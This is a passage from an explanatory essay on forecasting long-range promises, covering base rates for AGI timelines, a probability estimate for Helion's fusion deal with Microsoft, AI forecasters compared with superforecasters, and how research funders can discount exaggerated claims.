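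|---|---|---|---|
| 1920, when Arthur Eddington suggested that fusion powers the stars | 107 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| 1951, when American fusion research began | 76 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 2013, when the fusion company Helion began | 14 | 21% | 3.4% |
| 2023, when Helion signed its agreement with Microsoft | 4 | 44% | 3.7% |

The third column runs from 4% to 44% because the rule assumes an even chance of success in the first year. That assumption hardly matters after 76 failures, but it determines most of the answer after four. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) replaces the even chance with a much lower starting probability, f, which the forecaster has to choose. The second formula then becomes k / (n + k + 1/f − 1). With f set to 1%, as in the last column, the choice of start date changes the answer by a factor of two instead of twelve.

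Davidson applied this rule to artificial general intelligence, counting from 1956, and estimated about an 8% chance of it by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Part of that range comes from counting trials by research effort or computing power instead of years. The choice can matter a great deal, because a problem is more likely to be solved in a year when thousands of people work on it than in a year when ten do. Every version of the rule is for people who know little else. Laplace used it to calculate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, and added that someone who understood why it rises would be far more confident.

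### Multiplying the required steps

A forecaster who knows what has to happen can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. "Transformative" AI here means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so it requires cheap robots and enormous numbers of chips as well as capable software. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

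| Step by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Robots are cheap, good and plentiful | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
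| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The contest's judges had put the probability between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK and at OpenAI, wrote that the result surprised them too.

The usual objection is that this method pushes any answer towards zero. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and few people are comfortable assigning 98% to every step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had given him even odds at each of six stages.

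A chain of ten uncertain steps is unlikely to hold, so a low estimate can be right. The more serious error is to multiply the steps' probabilities as if they were independent when they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy, giving each of ten steps a 95% chance, or hard, giving each a 20% chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true would give each step 57.5%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%. The correct figure is about 30%, almost all of it from the easy case (half of 0.95¹⁰). Success at the first step is evidence that progress is easy, which should raise the estimate for the second step to 82% and, if that succeeds too, for the third to 92%.

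Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. They accept that the method builds in a low answer, but reply that they chose steps general enough to cover alternative routes and made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. For example, they assumed that in a world close to transformative AI, chip factories would be built much faster than today, but there would also be more regulation and a higher risk of war. This is a fair defence of the structure, but it doesn't show that they raised the later probabilities far enough.

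The third step lowers the final probability most. AI has improved faster since 2023 than most forecasters expected, but even if the first two steps were certain, the answer would rise only to 1.7%. If the third were also certain, it would be 10%. Their 16% for that step rests largely on a comparison with the computing done by a human brain, and they thought it 20% likely that the true requirement differs from the brain's by a factor of more than 10,000 in either direction. With an input that uncertain, a final answer of "under 1%" is too confident. Multiplying probabilities works better with three or four steps than with ten, and when the result can be compared with a base rate.

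### Helion's agreement with Microsoft

In May 2023 Helion (2023) announced that it would supply Microsoft with electricity from its first fusion power plant. The plant was "expected to be online by 2028" and would aim for at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up, or by the end of 2029. Helion's machine fires two rings of plasma at each other, squeezes them with magnets, and is meant to draw electricity from the expanding plasma without boiling water.

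The plant, called Orion, is now under construction in Washington state. The agreement includes financial penalties if Helion doesn't deliver, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. But *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that in 2026 Helion removed a prediction from its website that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. Helion now promises there only that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year. A Helion executive told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach 50 megawatts in 2028. By November the company was aiming for full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026).

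**Rewriting the claim.** The executive also said the contract requires Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028". These terms may not require Helion to supply any electricity, so it might satisfy them with a plant that takes more power from the grid than it returns. Most people who heard the 2023 announcement would consider that a broken promise.

*Will Helion Energy deliver 50 MW of fusion-generated electricity to Microsoft*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, has a much stricter test. Helion must deliver 50 megawatts before 2029 and show that fusion produces more energy than it takes to start and sustain the reaction. The person who wrote the question decides the outcome from public evidence. The question is a good attempt, but it leaves out the ramp-up year in the original announcement. A precise version for the company's current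 date would be: "By 31 December 2030, Orion has sent the grid at least 50 megawatts more than it drew, averaged over 30 consecutive days, according to the grid operator."

**Reference classes and base rates.** The answer depends heavily on what one compares Helion with.

| Reference class | Record | Implied chance for Helion |
|---|---|---|
| Private fusion companies' early promises | 0 of 4 kept | 17%, by Laplace's rule |
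| Years since 1951 | No fusion power on any grid | 5%, for anyone in the world |
| Green hydrogen due in 2023, approved or being built the year before | 8% of capacity on time | 8% |
| Large energy projects of all kinds | Almost two years late on average | Perhaps 30% |

The four companies in the first row are Helion, General Fusion, Lockheed and Tri Alpha. Daniel Jassby, a retired Princeton physicist, reports that between 2012 and 2014 they all predicted commercial fusion power by dates from 2018 to 2024. Jassby is a fierce critic of such companies and has called them "voodoo fusion" enterprises, but none of the four sells fusion power today. The 17% is too high because, with only four cases, the rule's starting assumption gets a third of the weight. The 30% is a guess from the average delay, and most of those projects were dams, power lines and other things that engineers already knew how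 to build. The hydrogen projects are the closest match commercially, since they also had approval or construction under way and needed a customer for an expensive product, so their 8% is a reasonable starting point.

**Adjusting.** Hydrogen plants use known physics, but Helion's fusion plant may not work. The company expected its prototype, Polaris, to produce electricity in 2024. Polaris has since heated plasma to 150 million degrees, a record for a private company, but by May 2026 no published result had confirmed that it produced net power. Neuhauser notes that Helion has changed the prototype's goal from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while using far more electricity than it makes.

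Outside physicists have raised more basic doubts. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he described himself as a pessimist about all fusion companies. John Slough, a co-founder who has split with Helion, told Scientific American that firing the plasmas together so fast makes them unstable. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, replies that Slough's models are outdated and that each pulse ends before many instabilities can grow. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Helion publishes very little data.

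We can combine this evidence with the base rate by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. We multiply the odds by how likely the evidence would be if the promise were going to be kept, divided by how likely it would be if it were going to fail. Suppose a late prototype and serious criticism from physicists are three times as likely for a promise that will fail. The odds then fall from 0.087 (a probability of 8%) to 0.029 (about 3%). Helion's money and building site count in its favour, but the hydrogen projects had those too, so raising the estimate for these advantages would count them twice.

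Multiplying the chances of each step gives a rough check. If there is a 15% chance that a prototype produces net electricity soon enough, a 25% chance that Orion then reaches 50 megawatts by the end of 2030, and an 80% chance that there are no fatal problems with fuel, permits or money, the product is also 3%. The agreement is weak support, because whoever picks the numbers for this calculation already knows the result of the first. Anything from 1% to 10% would be defensible.

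**Spreading over the years.** The three questions people might ask about the agreement have very different answers.

| What happens | By the end of | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Orion connects to the grid and operates in some form | 2028 | 30% |
| Orion supplies 50 megawatts net, as first promised | 2029 | Under 1% |
| Orion supplies 50 megawatts net, on the current schedule | 2030 | 3% |

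If the chance of first reaching 50 megawatts is 2% in each later year, the total rises to 12% by the end of 2035 and 21% by the end of 2040, leaving a 79% chance that it happens later or never. Experts disagree about the long run. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thinks somebody could have a pilot plant running in the 2030s. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024) disputes publicity that puts commercial fusion 10 to 20 years away.

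The most useful evidence for updating this estimate would be independent confirmation that a prototype has produced net electricity. Suppose there is an 80% chance of seeing this by the end of 2027 if Helion will meet its 2030 date, and a 5% chance if it won't. That confirmation would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the estimate from 3% to 33%. If 2027 ended without it, the estimate should fall to about 0.6%, even if Helion still stood by its date.

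Helion's earlier promises show why this last step matters. Kirtley said in 2014 that the company could have a reactor running in three years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion advances fusion energy program*. Someone who judged only the newest date would have ignored the earlier misses, each of which should have lowered the probability put on the next date.

### Training and averaging

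The numbers in such a calculation are judgements, and people can learn to make them better. In calibration training, they answer many questions with probabilities, see how often they were right at each level of confidence, and adjust. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a test from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned some forecasters to a course of about an hour on probability, common errors and the use of comparison classes. In each of four years, their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. But the questions mostly resolved within months, and nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to promises that take a decade.

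Averaging several people's estimates helps because their average squared error equals the squared error of their mean estimate plus the variance of their estimates. The mean's squared error therefore can't exceed their average error, and the gap grows as they disagree more. Suppose three people give Helion's 2030 date 1%, 3% and 20%, and Helion misses it. Their individual Brier scores, which are squared errors, average 0.0137. Their mean estimate of 8% scores 0.0064, and the variance accounts for the other 0.0073.

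A simple average can still be less accurate than the group's best member, and for unlikely events one high number can easily pull it up. The median here is 3%. Averaging the odds geometrically, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, gives 4%. No method of averaging removes an error that everyone shares, such as the underestimates of AI's mathematical ability in the 2022 tournament.

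### Paying for accuracy decades ahead

A forecaster has little reason to work hard on a question that resolves in 2050. The forecaster may not live to collect a prize, and at 5% interest, $100 paid in 25 years is worth about $30 today.

Markets have the same problem over much shorter periods. In April 2026, Manifold put the chance that Helion would deliver 50 megawatts before 2029 at 18%, although the company's 2023 schedule allowed until the end of 2029. A trader who was certain it wouldn't happen could have earned at most 22% by betting against it and waiting almost three years, so there was little incentive to correct the price.

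One remedy is to pay forecasters for accurate predictions of nearer events related to the distant one, such as net electricity from Polaris by 2027. This works if the events are strongly connected, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on early questions had no relation to people's views about extinction. Another remedy is to let people stake their reputations. The Long Bets site publishes wagers with the bettors' names and reasons, and gives the winnings to charity. Warren Buffett won a ten-year bet there that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds.

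Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a third approach in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Two groups forecast the same question without communicating, and the organisers reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If people expect the other group to try to forecast accurately, their best strategy is to do the same. The organisers can pay them at once instead of waiting for the outcome. In a test on questions with known answers, these forecasters were about as accurate as people paid for being right. But the method also rewards people for sharing a mistake. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists both thought AI very unlikely to win Olympiad gold by 2025, so each group would have scored well against the other despite being badly wrong.

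### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could make forecasting much cheaper, since they can research thousands of claims, average many attempts and update every day. People disagree about whether these systems already forecast as well as the best humans. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

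"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15%, which is weak evidence that the humans were more accurate. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that its statistical method for comparing them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

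Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in 2024 had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise theirs do better. This is its best point, because the institute compared AI systems that improve every few months with people who were not using their normal methods.

Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is less persuasive. It argues that a question such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo is really about data, because a sports database settles it. But nobody could look up the answer in advance, and it is good for a forecasting question to be easy to resolve.

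The company also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. In an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The Financial Times found that an AI system matched the market on American interest-rate decisions but relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on the same kind of decision, and cites one in September 2025 when they were 100% sure of a cut and market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. Being right at 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, and there are about eight such decisions a year, so this is weak evidence of better judgement.

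The institute is probably right that the best AI systems now match what superforecasters did on this test in 2024. We don't yet know whether they match a team of superforecasters at work, and neither side has tested them on ten-year promises. Copying market prices would be a particular weakness there, because few people trade on distant questions and the prices are unreliable. A system that copied Manifold's 18% for Helion would have been far too optimistic, as the company's own announcement showed.

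## How funders can allow for exaggerated promises

Whether Helion is a good investment depends on what success would be worth, what the attempt costs and what else the investor is paying for, as well as on the company's 3% chance of keeping its 2030 date.

### A portfolio of ten projects

Suppose a fund gives $10 million to each of ten projects. Every applicant claims an even chance of success, but the real chance is 10%, and each success would be worth $200 million. The expected benefit is:

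10 × 0.10 × $200 million = $200 million

The fund spends $100 million, so on average it doubles its money, even though nine in ten projects fail and every applicant overstated the odds fivefold. It would break even if each project had a 5% chance of success, which is about the share of the 101 promising medical discoveries that had become licensed treatments after two decades.

Applicants can also exaggerate the date and the size of the result. The table shows how much that matters if money earns 5% interest.

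| What happens | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Successes arrive on time and are worth $200 million each | $200 million |
| They arrive ten years late | $123 million |
| They are worth half as much | $100 million |
| They arrive ten years late and are worth half as much | $61 million |

The fund can therefore afford a low hit rate and long delays, but not if the successes also turn out much smaller than promised.

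If ten projects each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, there is a 35% chance that all ten fail (0.9¹⁰). If they all depend on the same theory, that chance is 90%. The expected benefit is the same in both cases only if ten successes are worth ten times as much as one, which is unlikely for ten cures for the same disease.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) note in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* that a funder with many largely independent projects can absorb failures better than a scientist whose career depends on one. But public officials answer to politicians, and may prefer steady small successes to frequent failures with an occasional large success, because an official whose first ten projects have all failed will find it hard to justify the fund.

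### The optimizer's curse

The fund in this example got typical projects, but real funders pick the ones that look best. A proposal can look best because it is good or because someone has overestimated it, so the chosen projects tend to do worse than expected. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The same effect makes the winning bidder's schedule too short even when every bidder is honest.

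*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example with three equally valuable options. If the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1, the highest will be too high by about 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it will be too high by about 2.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the funder picks the best option 73% of the time, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Their original paper reported a disappointment of 0.22 because of a simulation error.

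The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and to move it further when the estimate is less reliable:

adjusted estimate = α × claimed benefit + (1 − α) × average benefit of similar projects

α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)

Here σ_true is the standard deviation of the real benefits of similar projects, and σ_error is the standard deviation of the errors in the claims. Suppose similar projects have produced $20 million on average, and a funder is comparing a bold proposal with a modest one that already has a working prototype.

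| | Bold proposal | Modest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed benefit | $100 million | $50 million |
| σ_true | $20 million | $20 million |
| σ_error | $40 million | $10 million |
| α | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Adjusted estimate | $36 million | $44 million |

The modest proposal now looks better, although it claimed half as much. The formula corrects only for random error, so a funder should subtract any consistent exaggeration before applying it. If bold claims have been $30 million too high on average, the bold proposal's estimate falls to $30 million.

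The blogger titotal tested the adjustment on simulated charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Half the charities were speculative, with errors in their estimates four times as large as those of the well-evidenced half, but the real benefits of the two groups were the same on average. A funder who took the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. Always choosing the best of the well-evidenced charities saved nearly twice as many lives. With the adjustment, the funder chose a well-evidenced charity 90% of the time and was right in about 75% of cases.

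Real funders don't know either spread, as titotal acknowledges, and some use a rough discount instead. The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence that it raises incomes comes almost entirely from one experiment.

The formula also assumes that real benefits follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for ambitious research. In the ten-project fund, most projects are worth nothing and a few are worth $200 million. In such cases the formula can too heavily discount the rare proposal with good evidence for a very large result.

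### How well peer review predicts results

How much funders should discount a claim depends on how well anyone can tell good proposals from bad ones. Most research agencies rely on peer review for this, with panels of scientists scoring proposals. In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 projects that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared grants from the same year and panel, led by researchers with similar records. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents.

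Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data a year later in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because NIH now seldom funds proposals with worse scores. Within that group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would pick the more-cited grant about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. They suggest that reviewers could just identify the top fifth of proposals and let a lottery choose among them.

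These findings are compatible because citations vary so much that a score can hardly show which of two good proposals will do better, but a small average improvement is still worth having across thousands of grants. Even within the top 20%, grants with scores ten points worse had about 96 fewer citations on average. Part of that difference may exist only because newer grants had both better scores and more citations.

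Neither study could show what the rejected proposals would have achieved. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a partial test from 2009, when stimulus money let one NIH institute fund 165 proposals it would otherwise have rejected. These grants produced about as many citations per dollar as 458 grants that had qualified normally.

A "golden ticket" lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel. A Danish foundation has used such a rule since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Wang's own study tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, which had both reviewers' scores and later citations. Papers with one unusually keen reviewer ranked about the same in citations as papers picked at random, while those with the best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher. This is a reason to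 doubt that a lone supporter usually sees something the panel has missed. But the reviewers were judging finished papers, which are easier to assess than plans, and average citations may not reveal a rare breakthrough.

All of these studies measured publications, citations or patents, so they don't show whether reviewers can tell which applicants will deliver what they promised, or when.

### Funders who scored their own forecasts

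Staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, often attach forecasts to the grants they recommend, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022) reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 of these forecasts and marked 743 as true or false, and that about half of those 743 had come true.

The probabilities staff assigned were mostly well calibrated. The clearest exception was forecasts above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. Forecasts below 10% averaged 6% and came true 12% of the time, so staff may have been overconfident at both extremes.

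The overall Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The staff had a fair idea of how uncertain they were but were not very good at telling which predictions would come true. They wrote most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto was unsure whether spending longer would be worth it. Longer-range forecasts were no less accurate, though only 13% looked four or more years ahead, and staff may have avoided long-range questions that seemed hard.

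The person who made a forecast usually also scored it. Another 602 forecasts had come due but had not been marked true or false, many because staff wait to score them until a grant is up for renewal. Staff made the forecasts themselves, so the forecasts presumably already allowed for some optimism by applicants.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports similar results for 198 resolved forecasts. GiveWell's researchers were slightly too optimistic about events they considered likely, and both they and the organisations GiveWell funds were often too optimistic about timelines. One forecast about a water programme came due in April 2023, but the researchers could not score it because they had not yet done the analysis it depended on.

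Records like these could replace some of the guesswork in the shrinkage formula. Funders would also need to record promised and actual amounts, because a verdict of true or false doesn't show how far short a project fell.

### What a funder has to believe

A funder can also choose a form of payment that depends less on the promise being true.

| Design | What the funder has to believe in advance | Main weakness |
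|---|---|---|
| Full grant | The whole plan is likely enough to work | The funder pays even if it fails |
| Staged grant | The next stage is worth trying | Funders may not stop, or may stop the boldest work |
| Milestone payments | The milestones lead to the goal | Recipients prefer easy milestones |
| Readiness check | Tests show when a technology is ready | The parts may not work together |
| Prize | The target is worth the money, and someone can afford to try | Teams without capital can't compete |
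| Purchase commitment | The product will be worth the price | It offers little help with early research |

**Staged grants.** Suppose the ten-project fund first spends $2 million testing each project. Every project that would eventually succeed passes, and so does a third of the others. On average, the fund then pays the remaining $8 million each for only four projects. It spends $52 million in total instead of $100 million, for the same expected benefit of $200 million.

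A poor test could leave the fund worse off than no test, though. If the test also rejected half of the projects that would have succeeded, the fund's expected gain after costs would fall from $148 million to $52 million, compared with $100 million without any test.

Drug companies develop drugs in stages, and most programmes that reach Phase II stop there. Public funders have more trouble judging what to continue. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied whether scientists won renewals after about 103,000 rounds of NIH grants. NIH renewed the most disruptive tenth of projects 11 percentage points less often than the least disruptive tenth. Scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier work were 7 percentage points less likely to win a renewal than those who had moved least.

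Some of that penalty may be reasonable, since risky work fails more often. But when NIH renewed risky projects, patents cited the resulting papers more than those from safer projects, which suggests that NIH rejected too many risky ones. A funder can reduce this problem by naming in advance the result that would end the grant, so that reviewers don't stop a project merely for being unusual. This also makes it harder to keep paying for a failed project just because many people have come to depend on it.

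**Readiness checks.** A funder can hold back most of the money until engineers have shown that the main technologies work. NASA's record of schedule overruns supports this approach, but the Webb telescope passed its check and still launched seven years late. Under a strict check, a new technology also gets no money for the tests it must pass.

In 2023 the US Department of Energy chose eight companies for a programme that pays them for meeting milestones towards fusion pilot plants. *White House forges deals with fusion pioneers* (Behr, 2024) reported that the companies spent a year negotiating terms before agreeing to share an initial $46 million. A company that misses a milestone gets nothing for it. Recipients also pay at least half of the costs, and one of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, puts its share at over two-thirds in *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power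 plant maturity*.

Nuclear News' *Fusion fired up?* (2025) reports that three of the eight had met early milestones by January 2025. In June 2026 the department approved an early design from the laser-fusion company Xcimer. That October it finalised an agreement with Xcimer for up to $30.5 million more, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026).

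The eight companies raised over $350 million after the programme began, an official said in Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams*. It is hard to tell how much of this money the programme attracted, because an award may reassure investors, but the department had picked companies that investors were likely to favour anyway.

These results are weak evidence of when fusion power will arrive. The programme pays for designs, and one of the achievements the Department of Energy lists in *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy* is computer modelling of a laser target. The most ambitious companies hope to pass a review of their preliminary designs by the late 2020s and run a plant by the mid-2030s.

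Companies also help to choose the milestones, which an official quoted by Power Magazine described as "mutually negotiated". A company naturally prefers milestones that it expects to meet, and meeting those tells funders the least about whether the project will succeed. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of success. If 95% of eventual successes and 90% of failures would pass a milestone, passing it raises the chance only to 10.5%. If 80% of successes but only 10% of failures would pass, it raises the chance to 47%. Funders should therefore pay most for results that a failing project would be unlikely to produce.

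The fusion programme is modelled on a 2006 NASA scheme that paid companies for meeting milestones in developing cargo flights to the space station. NASA ended its agreement with one company, Rocketplane Kistler, after paying it about $32 million of a possible $207 million, because it had missed fundraising milestones. SpaceX succeeded, but reached the station in 2012, over two years later than planned. The milestone payments limited NASA's losses but did not make the companies' dates more accurate.

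Companies also have to trust the funder, because they are less likely to spend their own money on a milestone if they might not be paid for reaching it. *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the government published a plan to speed up fusion while proposing to cut the fusion budget by about $40 million.

In 1996 the X Prize Foundation offered a $10 million prize to the first private team to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks in a craft that could carry three people. SpaceShipOne won in October 2004, less than three months before the offer expired. The foundation didn't need to know which team would succeed, but a prize like this works only if someone is willing to pay for the attempt, for fame or later business. Paul Allen, who backed the winner, had spent more than $20 million.

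Virgin Galactic licensed the technology behind the winning flight and planned to carry passengers from 2007, but its first paying customers flew in 2023.

The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, offered $20 million to the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. The organisers extended the deadline several times, and the prize expired in March 2018 without a winner. They had paid teams over $5 million for intermediate milestones but kept the main prize money. A prize deadline is also a forecast, and these organisers were as over-optimistic as the people who make promises.

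In a purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product if somebody makes it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. The first deliveries came in 2010, and the vaccines have since reached well over 100 million children.

This is good evidence that a guaranteed market can increase supply, but weaker evidence that it can produce an invention, because one company had been selling an earlier version of the vaccine in rich countries since 2000. Médecins Sans Frontières also argued that the donors were overpaying large drug companies. A similar offer for an HIV vaccine in 1984 would have cost nothing so far, but it might not have sped up the vaccine's development, because a company can't pay for early research with money it will receive only if the research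 succeeds.

A buyer who pays only on delivery risks little, so Microsoft's agreement to buy Helion's electricity is weak evidence that Microsoft expected the plant to open on time.
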